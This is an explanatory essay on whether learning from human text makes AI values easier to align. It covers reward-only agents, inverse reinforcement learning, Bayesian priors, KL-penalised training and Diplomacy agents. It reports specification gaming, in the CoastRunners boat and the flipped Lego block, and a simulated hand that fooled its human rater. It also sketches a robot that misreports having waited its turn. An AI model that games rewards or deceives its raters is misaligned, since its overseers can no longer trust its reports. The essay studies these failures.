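# Does learning from human language make AI values easier to align?

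## The systems being compared and what "easier to align" means

Value alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose aims and conduct are good for people. Most advanced AI systems first learn to predict human writing, then learn from rewards. A smaller group learns from reward alone, without any human text. The best-known example is the game-playing program AlphaZero. Human writing contains many remarks about how people should treat each other, so a system that has learned from it might need less additional training to behave well.

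A robot whose training has rewarded only speed is told to fetch a prescription as quickly as possible, and there is a queue at the pharmacy. The example comes from Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), the robot could wait in line, deal politely with the pharmacists, or rob the place and run, and without further guidance it would learn that robbery is the fastest and cheapest option. The reward wouldn't penalize the milder offence of pushing people aside either. Riedl explains in Science Friday's *How Do You Teach a Robot Right From Wrong* that such robots are not intentionally rude but are trying to "super-optimize". Most people would wait their turn without being told. The question is whether a system that had learned from thousands of stories and complaints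 about queue-jumpers would be any closer to doing so than one that had learned from none.

### Basic terms

A *reward* is a number given to a learning system to show how well it has done. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) gives one of the simplest examples, the board game Go, which has a single reward at the end for a win or a loss.

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used "policy networks" to select moves (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*).

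*Reinforcement learning* (RL) improves a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward, and training makes actions that led to higher reward more likely. If the pharmacy robot happens to shove someone on one trial and gets home four minutes sooner, it will shove more often on later trials.

*Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. For example, it learns to give "queue" a high probability after the words "she joined the back of the". *Post-training* is any later training that turns this text predictor into an assistant or an agent. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) describes a common form of it, in which people rate each of the model's answers with a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

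A *prior* is what a learner favours before it sees the evidence for the task at hand. A robot with a prior against shoving would avoid shoving people on its first visit to a pharmacy, before it had received any reward or complaint. This matters because an agent that learns how to behave while doing the task may do harm until it has finished learning. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) makes this point in arguing for a prior learned from text. The text it uses is *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does.

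A *norm* is a group's shared expectation about how people ought to behave, such as waiting one's turn. Norms vary by place and date. The comic strip that Frazier and colleagues used as data has run since 1940, but they used only the instalments from 1995 to 2017 because its conventions had changed so much. They also note that their data represent Western, specifically American, values. Conformity to norms is therefore a narrower target than value alignment, which they define as pursuing only what benefits humans. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) explicitly adopts the narrower target and calls it "normative alignment", meaning fitting the norms of one given group. Text is good evidence of what a group expects but weaker evidence of what is good for people, and a group's norms can be bad.

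### Five kinds of learner

Between AlphaZero and a chatbot lie several intermediate designs, which differ in how much human material they learn from and where it enters.

| Kind of learner | What it learns from | Example | Where human norms could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Trial and error, from random starting weights | AlphaZero | The reward and the environment |
| Reward plus records of human behaviour, without language | Recorded human games, then games against itself | AlphaGo (the 2016 version) | Habits visible in the recorded actions |
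| Reward-trained agent with a component learned from text | A task reward, plus a score from a text classifier | The text-adventure agent of Al Nahian and colleagues | The classifier |
| Language model with light post-training | A large body of human text, then examples and human ratings | OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) | The text and the ratings |
| Language model after heavy RL | Human text, then long RL on problems with checkable answers | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | The text and any human feedback, so far as their effects survive the RL |

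These categories overlap. InstructGPT also went through some RL, so the last two rows differ in how much RL they involve and where the reward comes from. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language, is hard to place. According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), it started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more through RL, so roughly one proof in a thousand was human.

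Comparing AlphaZero, at the top of the table, with InstructGPT, at the bottom, is nearly worthless for judging whether human language makes values easier to align. The two systems differ in task, network design and kind of reward, as well as in the amount of human data, which ranges from none for AlphaZero to a large library's worth for InstructGPT. Go also involves no bystanders, so AlphaZero's record in the game contains no evidence about how it would treat them.

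AlphaGo and its successors make a closer pair, since they play the same game. AlphaGo learned by studying games between humans, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019). Later versions needed no human data or prior knowledge beyond the rules, and eventually did without the rules too, according to Communications of the ACM. These versions differ in whether they learned from human *behaviour*, though DeepMind also redesigned the networks between them. None of them learned from human language. DORA and Diplodocus, two programs that play the negotiation game Diplomacy, make a similar pair. DORA was trained without human games and Diplodocus with them, and neither learned from language, but they at least play a game in which cooperation matters.

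Al Nahian and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of something learned from text. They train the same RL agent in the same small text-based worlds, with and without an additional score for how acceptable each action is. In their introductory example, a post-office robot earns reward for every form it stamps but none for helping a customer. The additional score is meant to give it credit for helping. The task and its reward stay fixed, so any difference in behavior must come from the score or from how the researchers combine it with the reward.

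However, the score reflects two kinds of training. The classifier behind it starts from a language model pretrained on ordinary text, then learns from comic-strip sentences labelled proper or improper according to which character performed the action. If the agent behaves better, the improvement could come from the pretraining or from the labelled sentences. The rest of the agent hardly uses language, because the researchers simplified the worlds so that it can recognise a location by its name without learning to read the descriptions.

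For the two language-model rows, the useful comparison is between one model before and after further RL. Comparing InstructGPT with DeepSeek-R1 would mix the effect of RL with differences in size, date, training text and company. Because the model has read human text in both conditions, the before-and-after comparison can measure whether something learned from text lasts through further RL, but not how much the text contributed.

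An ideal experiment would train two agents with the same network, tasks and reward, one starting from pretrained weights and the other from random ones. A third agent, pretrained on text with the moral and social content removed, would help separate the effect of norms from the effect of language in general. In practice, the agent without pretraining may not be competent enough for a useful comparison. Silver and Sutton, who advocate RL, concede that past reward-trained agents did not progress from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world. An agent that starts from random weights may never find the pharmacy, in which case it has no chance to jump the queue there. Any comparison of conduct therefore has to use agents of roughly equal ability, or researchers will mistake incompetence for restraint.

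### What "easier to align" means

One system is easier to align than another if it needs less human effort to reach the same standard of conduct, or reaches a higher standard with the same effort. The effort might be labelled examples, ratings, demonstrations or hours of supervision. The work has three parts, and any of them could be the one that has become easier.

*Identification* is picking out the right values. In the pharmacy, this means finding out that people in a queue expect to be served in order, that a person in obvious distress may go ahead, and that taking medicine without paying is worse than being slow. Text could plausibly help a lot, because people write such things down, but it may not cover the case at hand or may record the norms of the wrong group.

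*Adoption* is getting the system to act on those values. A robot might have a component that correctly labels "he shoved past the old man" as wrong, yet still shove people because its policy is rewarded for speed. One part of a system can judge actions while another chooses them, as in the agent built by Al Nahian and colleagues. They warn that adding a moral reward to the task reward is hard to tune, and can produce a policy that neither respects the norms nor finishes the task. In a language model, the same network both represents the norms and chooses the action, which may make it easier to connect the two, although the model can describe bad conduct just as well as good conduct.

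*Persistence* means keeping the values under further training and in new situations. The robot that waits its turn might stop doing so if its owner trains it on another ten thousand errands and rewards speed. It could also move to a hospital emergency department, where the sickest patients are treated first and a strict queue would be the wrong norm.

AlphaGo shows, in a setting with no moral content, how far a system can move from a human starting point. It began by learning from human games. In its second game against Lee Sedol, it played move 37, and Dean recounts that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing that move at one in ten thousand. Self-play (RL against copies of itself) and searching ahead had taken the program well outside the habits it started with. Departing from human practice was a success in Go, but it is a risk when the practice is something like waiting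 one's turn.

Success at one of these parts is weak evidence about the others. A model could score well on a test of moral knowledge, which is evidence of identification, and still fail at adoption. Good behaviour at release is evidence of adoption, but it doesn't establish persistence.

### The reward-only route as a live project

Reward-only training matters more to this question because it did not end with board games. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, want to take learning from experience much further. Their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that imitating people produces broad competence but limits further progress. When a human expert judges an action in advance, the system cannot discover anything the expert fails to appreciate. The standard example is AlphaGo's Move 37, which commentators took for a mistake.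 Kahn points out that human raters might have given it a thumbs down.

Silver and Sutton would replace such advance judgements with "grounded" rewards, which are signals that arise from an action's consequences. Their examples include heart rate, exam results, profit and carbon dioxide levels. People can also supply grounded signals. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report how it tasted, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

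Their proposal relies on people more than the slogan of going beyond human data suggests. In a footnote they write that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. They also sketch a reward that the user can steer. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output the reward as a single number. If the user asked the agent to "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked, then adjust the combination according to the user's later satisfaction. In this way, a small amount of human data would direct a large amount of autonomous learning.

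The essay does not specify where the network that turns an English request into a sensible choice of signals would get its understanding of English. A pretrained language model is the obvious candidate. The agent's policy might then start from random weights, but its reward would depend on human text.

Silver and Sutton argue that trial and error can often correct a bad reward. If an agent were told to make paperclips, its reward could be changed at the first signs of human concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton grant that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods, and that systems which move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. Trial and error also corrects the reward only after something has gone wrong. In the pharmacy, the robot has to push somebody first,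 and that person's complaint then has to count in the reward even though they are not the robot's user. A prior against pushing people, learned from text, would prevent the push if the robot acted on it.

Silver has since put the case against human data more bluntly. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), he likens human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and imagines a language model released into a world where people believed the Earth was flat. Without contact with the real world, the model would go on believing it. This is a fair argument about facts, which observation can overturn, but it applies poorly to norms. Observation can show that people get angry when a robot shoves them, but whoever designs the robot's reward decides whether their anger lowers it. The argument is also about capability, so the claim that avoiding human data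 is safer needs separate support.

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company formed two months earlier. Kahn reports second-hand that Silver described its aim as "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Superintelligence here means AI smarter than any human. Silver told WIRED that such a system ought to come up with its own kinds of government and economics, as well as new science and technology. Unlike Go, government and economics have no final score, and proposals about them are largely about how people should treat each other.

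The company has enough money for its plan to be taken seriously. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, the largest seed round (a start-up's first major funding) ever in Europe (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). The UK government announced that its Sovereign AI fund would invest alongside the state-owned British Business Bank (*UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, 2026). It did not disclose the fund's stake, but said the fund typically invests £1 million to £10 million. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

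It is unclear how strictly Ineffable will keep to reward alone. Kahn wrote in the January article that "purists such as Silver" believe AI must discard human knowledge and learn from scratch. But according to the government, the systems will learn by interacting with their environment "instead of being trained only on vast amounts of existing data", and "only" leaves room for some human data.

In September 2026 the company hired six people as cofounders, four of them former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's. Kahn reports that Junhyuk Oh, who led the RL work on DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar, will run RL, and that Wojciech Czarnecki will oversee the science team. Czarnecki's earlier research is the most relevant to norms. He studied groups of agents that have to learn to cooperate or compete, including teams playing capture the flag in a video game. A system without human text would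 be most likely to learn anything resembling a social rule from repeated dealings with other agents.

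## Why values cannot be read off behaviour alone, and what a prior changes

Instead of writing a reward by hand, an engineer could let the pharmacy robot watch the customers. Nearly all of them wait their turn, so a robot that copied them would wait too. But if the robot has to do something no customer does, such as collecting forty prescriptions at once while people queue behind it, it can't rely on copying and needs some information about why people wait.

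*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the usual way to infer a reward from behaviour. Whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns a given reward, IRL starts with a policy, or with records of somebody following one, and searches for a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000) identified the main difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they showed that many rewards fit any given behaviour. A recent textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), still calls the problem "inherently ill-posed".

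Some of this ambiguity is harmless, and some can be resolved. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that doubling every number in a reward doesn't change how a person should act, so a learner doesn't need to tell the two rewards apart. A customer who waits might care about fairness or might only fear the security guard, but watching the same customer in a shop without a guard would help to show which. Amin and Singh therefore let the learner choose the environments in which it observes. However, their setting assumes that the person behaves optimally, which real people don't do.

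### One policy, three sets of values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of optimal behaviour. They describe a person by an unknown reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and an unknown *planner* p, which represents everything that turns wants into actions, including biases, forgetfulness and bad planning. Applying the planner to the reward gives the person's policy, p(R) = π. The observer sees only π. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows π perfectly in every situation, so further observation would not help.

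Take a customer who always waits. At least three explanations fit.

| The customer's planner | Reward for waiting | Reward for pushing in | What the customer does | What a robot maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Waits | Wait |
| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Waits | Push in |
| Fixed: waits whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Waits | Either |

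More generally, for any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the opposite values explain the behaviour exactly as well. There is also always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π, and it is compatible with any reward, including zero.

The last column of the table shows why this matters. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two researchers, points out that two sets of values that predict identical behaviour are not interchangeable for a robot that will act on one of them, whereas two physical theories that make identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann quantify the danger with a theorem from earlier work. A policy's *regret* is how much less it earns than the best it could have earned. Whatever policy the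 robot follows, some reward compatible with the evidence gives it at least half the largest possible regret. Visiting more shops doesn't help, because the anti-rational customer behaves like the rational one in all of them.

### Why preferring the simplest explanation does not help

The anti-rational customer sounds absurd, and a natural reply is that a sensible learner should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann test this reply using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the most general measure of simplicity they know. The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

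Adding a couple of minus signs turns a program for (p, R) into one for (−p, −R). The two explanations therefore have almost the same length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. An explanation with no values, "always do π, and want nothing", is even simpler. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy π, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for π, and this one is barely longer than that program.

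A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour probably has to be longer than a program that only reproduces it, because the explanation includes facts about bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods. A full explanation would include how strong this "anchoring" effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that only reproduces the purchases can leave out how much of each price was due to bias.

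The results about minus signs and empty values are proved, provided that the programming language can express operations like negation briefly. (Somebody could design a language in which the true explanation of human behaviour has the code "0", but they would have to know the explanation first.) The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, supported by evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. The tie between R and −R doesn't depend on that conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify a person's values.

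IRL works in practice because its users assume something about the planner. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out a common choice, *noisy rationality*, in which the probability that a person takes a course of action τ is proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is its total reward. This excludes the anti-rational customer by assumption. The model handles occasional mistakes well but not systematic ones. If a man buys chocolate at the till every day and regrets it every evening, the model will infer that he values chocolate above his health. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out precisely how far real behaviour may depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

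Looking inside the person might help, and Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a strong hand that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and be judging by the odds, or she may love him, want him to win, and think from his confident manner that he has the better cards. Her call fits both explanations. If an observer could read her thoughts as program code, a step that estimates her chances from the cards would point to money, and one that estimates them from Bob's behaviour would point to love. But the observer would have to be sure what each piece of the code referred to. Even complete knowledge of an algorithm may not be enough. *Humans have no values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider tells it to switch to another, and finds three natural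 candidates for what it "wants".

### What people add by talking

Most people would find out what Alice wanted by asking her, or by hearing her complain to a friend afterwards. Human writing contains a lot of this kind of evidence. For example, an account might say that a man pushed to the front of a queue because his daughter was having an asthma attack, and that he apologised and later wished he had explained himself first. A statement like "I shouldn't have done that" helps separate the planner from the reward, because it marks the action as a mistake and therefore as poor evidence of what the speaker wanted.

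But speech is also behaviour. If π includes everything a person would ever say, the proof still holds, and an anti-rational person with the opposite values would say the same things. Text helps only a learner that assumes something about speakers, such as that people who express regret usually mean it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*. The learner needs it to choose between explanations that fit the same observations, so no observation can establish it.

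A learner can't identify a person's values by simplicity alone, but simplicity starts to help once the learner makes even a weak assumption of this kind about what people say. In Armstrong's *Normative assumptions: regret* (2017), a person receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy with the sword or unhappy with the phone. If the learner assumes these remarks are sincere, it can conclude that the person prefers the sword, but not that the person is rational. An anti-rational person might want the sword, try to lie about wanting it, and tell the truth by mistake. But if the person also repeatedly takes steps to get the sword, that explanation requires a more complicated planner, one that is competent at getting swords and incompetent at talking about them.

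The assumption is only roughly true. People thank relatives for presents they dislike, for example. In a follow-up, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), Armstrong considers training a system to discount such remarks with a database of labelled lies, but objects that the labels are just more human statements. He also asks why everybody calls anchoring a bias. Suppose a shopper offers less after hearing a low random number, after the seller insults them, or after the seller insults them on a worldwide broadcast. The offer could fall by the same amount each time, yet Armstrong would call the first case a bias and the last perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between. These judgements depend on a shared view of what ought to matter to people, and different cultures would judge the cases differently.

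Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share normative assumptions, since they so often agree about who is being irrational. Text is a large record of those assumptions, and training a system to predict text encourages it to learn them, because they help it guess what comes after "I can't believe I". Whoever designs the system must still choose whether it treats those assumptions as correct. There may also be no single reward function R to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the idea that people approximately maximise any utility function, and argues that they partly construct their preferences and hold values that don't fit on one scale. On that view, text will contain real contradictions that a system can't resolve by reading more of it.

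Robot experiments give a small example of language clarifying what actions leave ambiguous. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to carry a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. One demonstrated path could mean "keep close to the person", "avoid the laptop" or both. The instruction "stay away" is also ambiguous, but together the path and the instruction usually indicate the laptop. A language model read each instruction and listed which of 19 measurements of the scene mattered, and training penalised the learned reward for responding to the others. An earlier method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well. That method also received the instructions, so the gain came from using a pretrained model to infer from them which measurements were relevant. When the instructions were deliberately vague, the model recovered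 the intended meaning 76.4% of the time.

The kind of language matters too. In the simulations of *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), instructions such as "stand here" worked best when the speaker knew which situation the listener was in, and descriptions of what is valuable worked best across many possible situations. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found that language was better for teaching harder tasks, while demonstrations might be best for simple ones. In a new pharmacy, the rule "people who came first are served first" will be more useful to a learner than a recording of someone standing still.

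### How much evidence a good prior saves

Bayes' rule gives a way to count what text might save. Let V be a candidate set of values and E the evidence so far, such as a list of human judgements. Then

P(V | E) = P(E | V) · P(V) / Σ P(E | V′) · P(V′),

where the sum runs over all the candidates V′. P(V) is the prior probability of V, and P(E | V) is the probability of seeing the evidence if V were the right target. A candidate gains when it predicts the evidence better than the others do on average. It is convenient to measure the gain in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles a candidate's probability relative to the competition.

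The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the prior probability of human values in any system. Suppose a learner without text gives human values a prior of 2⁻³⁰⁰. It needs at least about 300 bits of evidence before they become a serious candidate. If a learner with text starts with a prior of 2⁻¹², or one in 4,096, it needs at least about 12 bits.

Suppose the evidence consists of yes-or-no judgements from people who answer wrongly at random 20% of the time. The most informative question splits the remaining candidates evenly, so that "yes" and "no" each have probability one half. A correct answer multiplies the right target's probability by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, a gain of 0.678 bits, while a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, a loss of 1.322 bits. The average gain is 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322, or about 0.278 bits per judgement. The first learner therefore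 needs at least roughly 1,079 judgements and the second 44.

An error rate of 20% is realistic. Two people who each err independently 20% of the time will agree on 68% of questions with two options. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) collected agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three projects that trained language models on human ratings. Even a perfect rater provides at most one bit of information per choice between two options, as Hwang and colleagues note, and they add that learning one reward this way often takes thousands of queries.

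The calculation gives a lower limit on the number of judgements needed by an ideal learner that always asks the best question, and real training is much less efficient. It also assumes that learning from text raises the prior probability of the *right* target. If most of what people write assumed that the rich should be served first, a learner trained on text could give a fair queue a lower prior probability than a learner with no initial preference would, and so need more judgements to learn it.

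### When the wrong target fits just as well

A prior learned from text raises the probability of other targets along with the right one, including "what raters approve of". People write a great deal about pleasing teachers, bosses and customers, so a text-trained learner could easily give this target a prior of 2⁻¹⁰, four times that of "what is good for people" in the example above. The two targets give the same answer on most questions, such as whether shoving is wrong.

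Dividing Bayes' rule for one target by Bayes' rule for the other shows what follows:

P(good | E) / P(approved | E) = [P(E | good) / P(E | approved)] · [P(good) / P(approved)].

If both targets predict each judgement equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the odds stay at one to four, whether there are 44 judgements or 44,000. Only cases where the targets predict different judgements can change the odds, such as when the robot pushes in while nobody is looking and reports that it waited.

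Such cases don't help if the same raters judge them from the same report. The deceived rater approves, as the target "what raters approve of" predicts, so the judgement makes that wrong target more probable. The evidence has to come from someone who knows more, such as a rater who has seen the security footage. The learner has probably learned the difference between serving people and flattering them from text, but knowing the difference gives it no reason to favour either one.

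Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a closely related result about users with biases. Their user repeatedly chooses among options that sometimes succeed, and an AI system sees only the choices. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but the user misremembers 40% of the failures as successes. The success rate then seems to the user to be 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, so they behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 70% of the time. The system's initial odds between the two explanations therefore never change, however long it watches.

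A system can detect some biases by intervening. If it makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what they already believe, keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues show that a finite run of such failures can separate the two with as little error as desired, provided the biased user is already confident enough. The method fails for a user who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, because that user responds to forced failures just as an unbiased user does. Making a user's choices fail on purpose also harms the user.

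### Experiments with human-like representations

A prior over values can be as modest as a sense of which actions are similar, rather than a list of complete moral theories. If someone scolds a robot for pushing past an old man, the robot should also become less likely to snatch his parcel, but it will only do so if it treats pushing and snatching as similar. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether learners pick up human values faster when they judge similarity more as humans do.

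The researchers wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Pay for a nice cup of coffee at the local cafe". Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another two hundred rated the actions from 0 to 100, with twenty people assigned to each of ten scales, including morality, fairness, honesty and popularity. The researchers then compared similarity scores from 20 language models, old and new, with the human similarity ratings. The rank correlations ranged from 0.063 to 0.396, and GPT-4 had the highest.

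A simple learning agent used each set of scores as its fixed measure of which actions were alike. For 1,000 steps, it chose from ten actions at a time, drawn from only 25 of the 50 actions, and received a reward close to the average human rating. It then chose among the other 25 without further learning. The researchers ran this 100 times for each model.

Agents with more human-like similarity scores did better, especially on actions they hadn't tried. For morality, the correlation between human-likeness and average reward was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on the new actions. The correlation with the number of immoral actions (those rated below 50) was −0.69 on the new actions. During learning it was +0.14, whereas safer learning should give a negative correlation. Compassion, integrity and loyalty showed the same pattern. Wynn and colleagues explain that the more human-like agents took more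 actions just under the cutoff but far fewer severely bad ones. That is plausible, but the simple count of bad actions during learning still doesn't support the safety claim for those four scales. For ratings of how difficult an action is, human-likeness brought no significant benefit on new actions.

As a control, the researchers built a set of scores that treated two actions as alike if their descriptions had similar numbers of letters. An agent with these scores took about 594 immoral actions in 1,000 steps while learning, and one with the human scores took about 38. When the researchers rewarded long descriptions instead of moral actions, the length-based agent learned better. Human-like similarity therefore helps with human values in particular. In separate simulations, the researchers gradually corrupted a perfect set of similarity scores, and beyond a certain point an agent using them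 as its prior did worse than one that ignored similarity.

All 20 models in these experiments had learned from text, so the experiments do not compare models trained with and without it. The models also differed in size and design, not only in how closely their scores matched human ones. The best evidence that similarity itself causes the improvement comes from a further test in which the researchers gradually shifted each model's scores towards the human ones, and every model performed better. Nine chat models that read the descriptions and chose their own actions took almost no immoral ones, averaging fewer than three per run at worst. Post-training had already taught those models a good deal about acceptable behaviour, so the result can't be credited to pretraining alone. All the agents received human approval as their reward, so the experiments don't show what they would do if they were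 rewarded for speed.

### Anchoring a policy to a prior

When the reward is for speed, a prior has to compete with it. The usual way to train a language model on human ratings makes this competition explicit. The model earns reward for good answers and pays a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A number β sets the size of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the policy with the best total score is

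π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

Here π₀(a) is the probability that the original model gives to action a, r(a) is the reward for that action, and ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to one. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior, exp(r(a)/β) in the role of the evidence, and the trained model as the updated distribution. However, this prior is over *actions*, while the one in the earlier example was over values, so it can give waiting a high probability without containing any reason for waiting.

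Suppose a robot's original policy waits 99% of the time and pushes in 1% of the time, and the reward is higher for pushing in because it is quicker. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for the other gives

π(push) / π(wait) = (0.01 / 0.99) · exp((r(push) − r(wait)) / β).

Pushing in becomes the more likely action once its reward advantage divided by β exceeds ln 99, about 4.6. When this ratio is 3, the robot pushes in about 17% of the time. At 5 it pushes in 60% of the time, and at 10 more than 99%.

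The protection grows slowly as the prior gets stronger. If the original policy pushed in only once in a million visits, the threshold would be about 13.8, so making the action ten thousand times rarer only triples the reward needed to bring it back. Only an action with a prior of exactly zero stays ruled out however large the reward. Without the penalty, the prior has no effect on the best policy, which always takes the action with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this "distribution collapse" and list cases from translation to story-writing in which models trained for reward alone became repetitive and less fluent.

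The formula describes the ideal end of training, which real training only approximates, so experiments are needed to find how much of a prior survives in practice. The formula also works for a prior from any source. Diplodocus, for example, was anchored to a policy learned from human games.

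## Game-playing agents trained without text

An agent trained on reward alone can learn what people want only from that reward and its surroundings. Games make it easy to see what these sources leave out, because the score is explicit and anyone can compare it with what players think the game is about.

OpenAI trained an RL agent on CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game. Most players understand that they should finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the score comes from hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and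 going the wrong way round the track.

This is a case of specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer wanted (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). Krakovna and colleagues trace the boat's behaviour to rewards given along the way, which make a task easier to learn but can change which policy is best. In another example, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues add that better RL algorithms make the problem worse because they can find loopholes that weaker ones would miss.

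People who play CoastRunners use what they already know about races in general. OpenAI suggested several ways to give an agent similar knowledge, including human demonstrations, human ratings, and a "common sense" reward learned from many similar games. None of these needs language, and each can fail. An agent that learned from racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road is never serious. Krakovna and colleagues describe a failure of human ratings, in which a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the person rating it thought it had grasped the object.

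A designer could fix the reward in CoastRunners by rewarding only finishing the race. In the board game Diplomacy, the reward already matches the aim, which is to win, but agents trained without human data still have trouble playing it with people.

### Diplomacy without human games

Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe with 75 locations, 34 of which are supply centres. A player who controls 18 supply centres wins. On each turn, the players write an order for each of their units and reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring location, carry another unit across water, or support another unit's hold or move, even if that unit belongs to a rival. Players can hardly win without this kind of cooperation, although only one of them can win. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their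 orders.

If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score about 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average about 14.3% each.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained DORA to play this game without any human data. A player may have up to 17 units with about 26 legal orders each, so a turn often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations. To handle this, DORA uses two neural networks, both starting from random weights. A proposal network generates promising sets of orders for every player, and a value network estimates how well each player will do from the resulting position. The program then searches among these sets of orders for an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain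 by changing only their own strategy. It plays that equilibrium against copies of itself, with some random choices for exploration. Training then adjusts the value network towards the equilibrium's expected scores and the proposal network towards its moves.

On its own, the loop would miss any good set of orders that the proposal network didn't suggest. DORA therefore takes suggestions that look good, randomly changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, and keeps the altered version that does best against the current equilibrium.

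Bakhtin and colleagues first tested the method on a two-player version, France against Austria. DORA, which was trained without any human games, played 26 games against top human players and averaged 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. It won all 13 of its games as Austria and also did well as France, which players consider much harder to play. Its play against people was superhuman, but an opponent trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of the time.

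For the seven-player game, the researchers trained a new DORA from scratch. They tested agents by putting one copy of an agent in a game with six copies of another. DipNet is an earlier program that imitates human games, and SearchBot is a stronger one that combines imitation with looking one turn ahead. The "human-started" agent learned by self-play much as DORA did, but its networks were first trained on human games, and it drew its candidate moves from a fixed model of human play throughout training.

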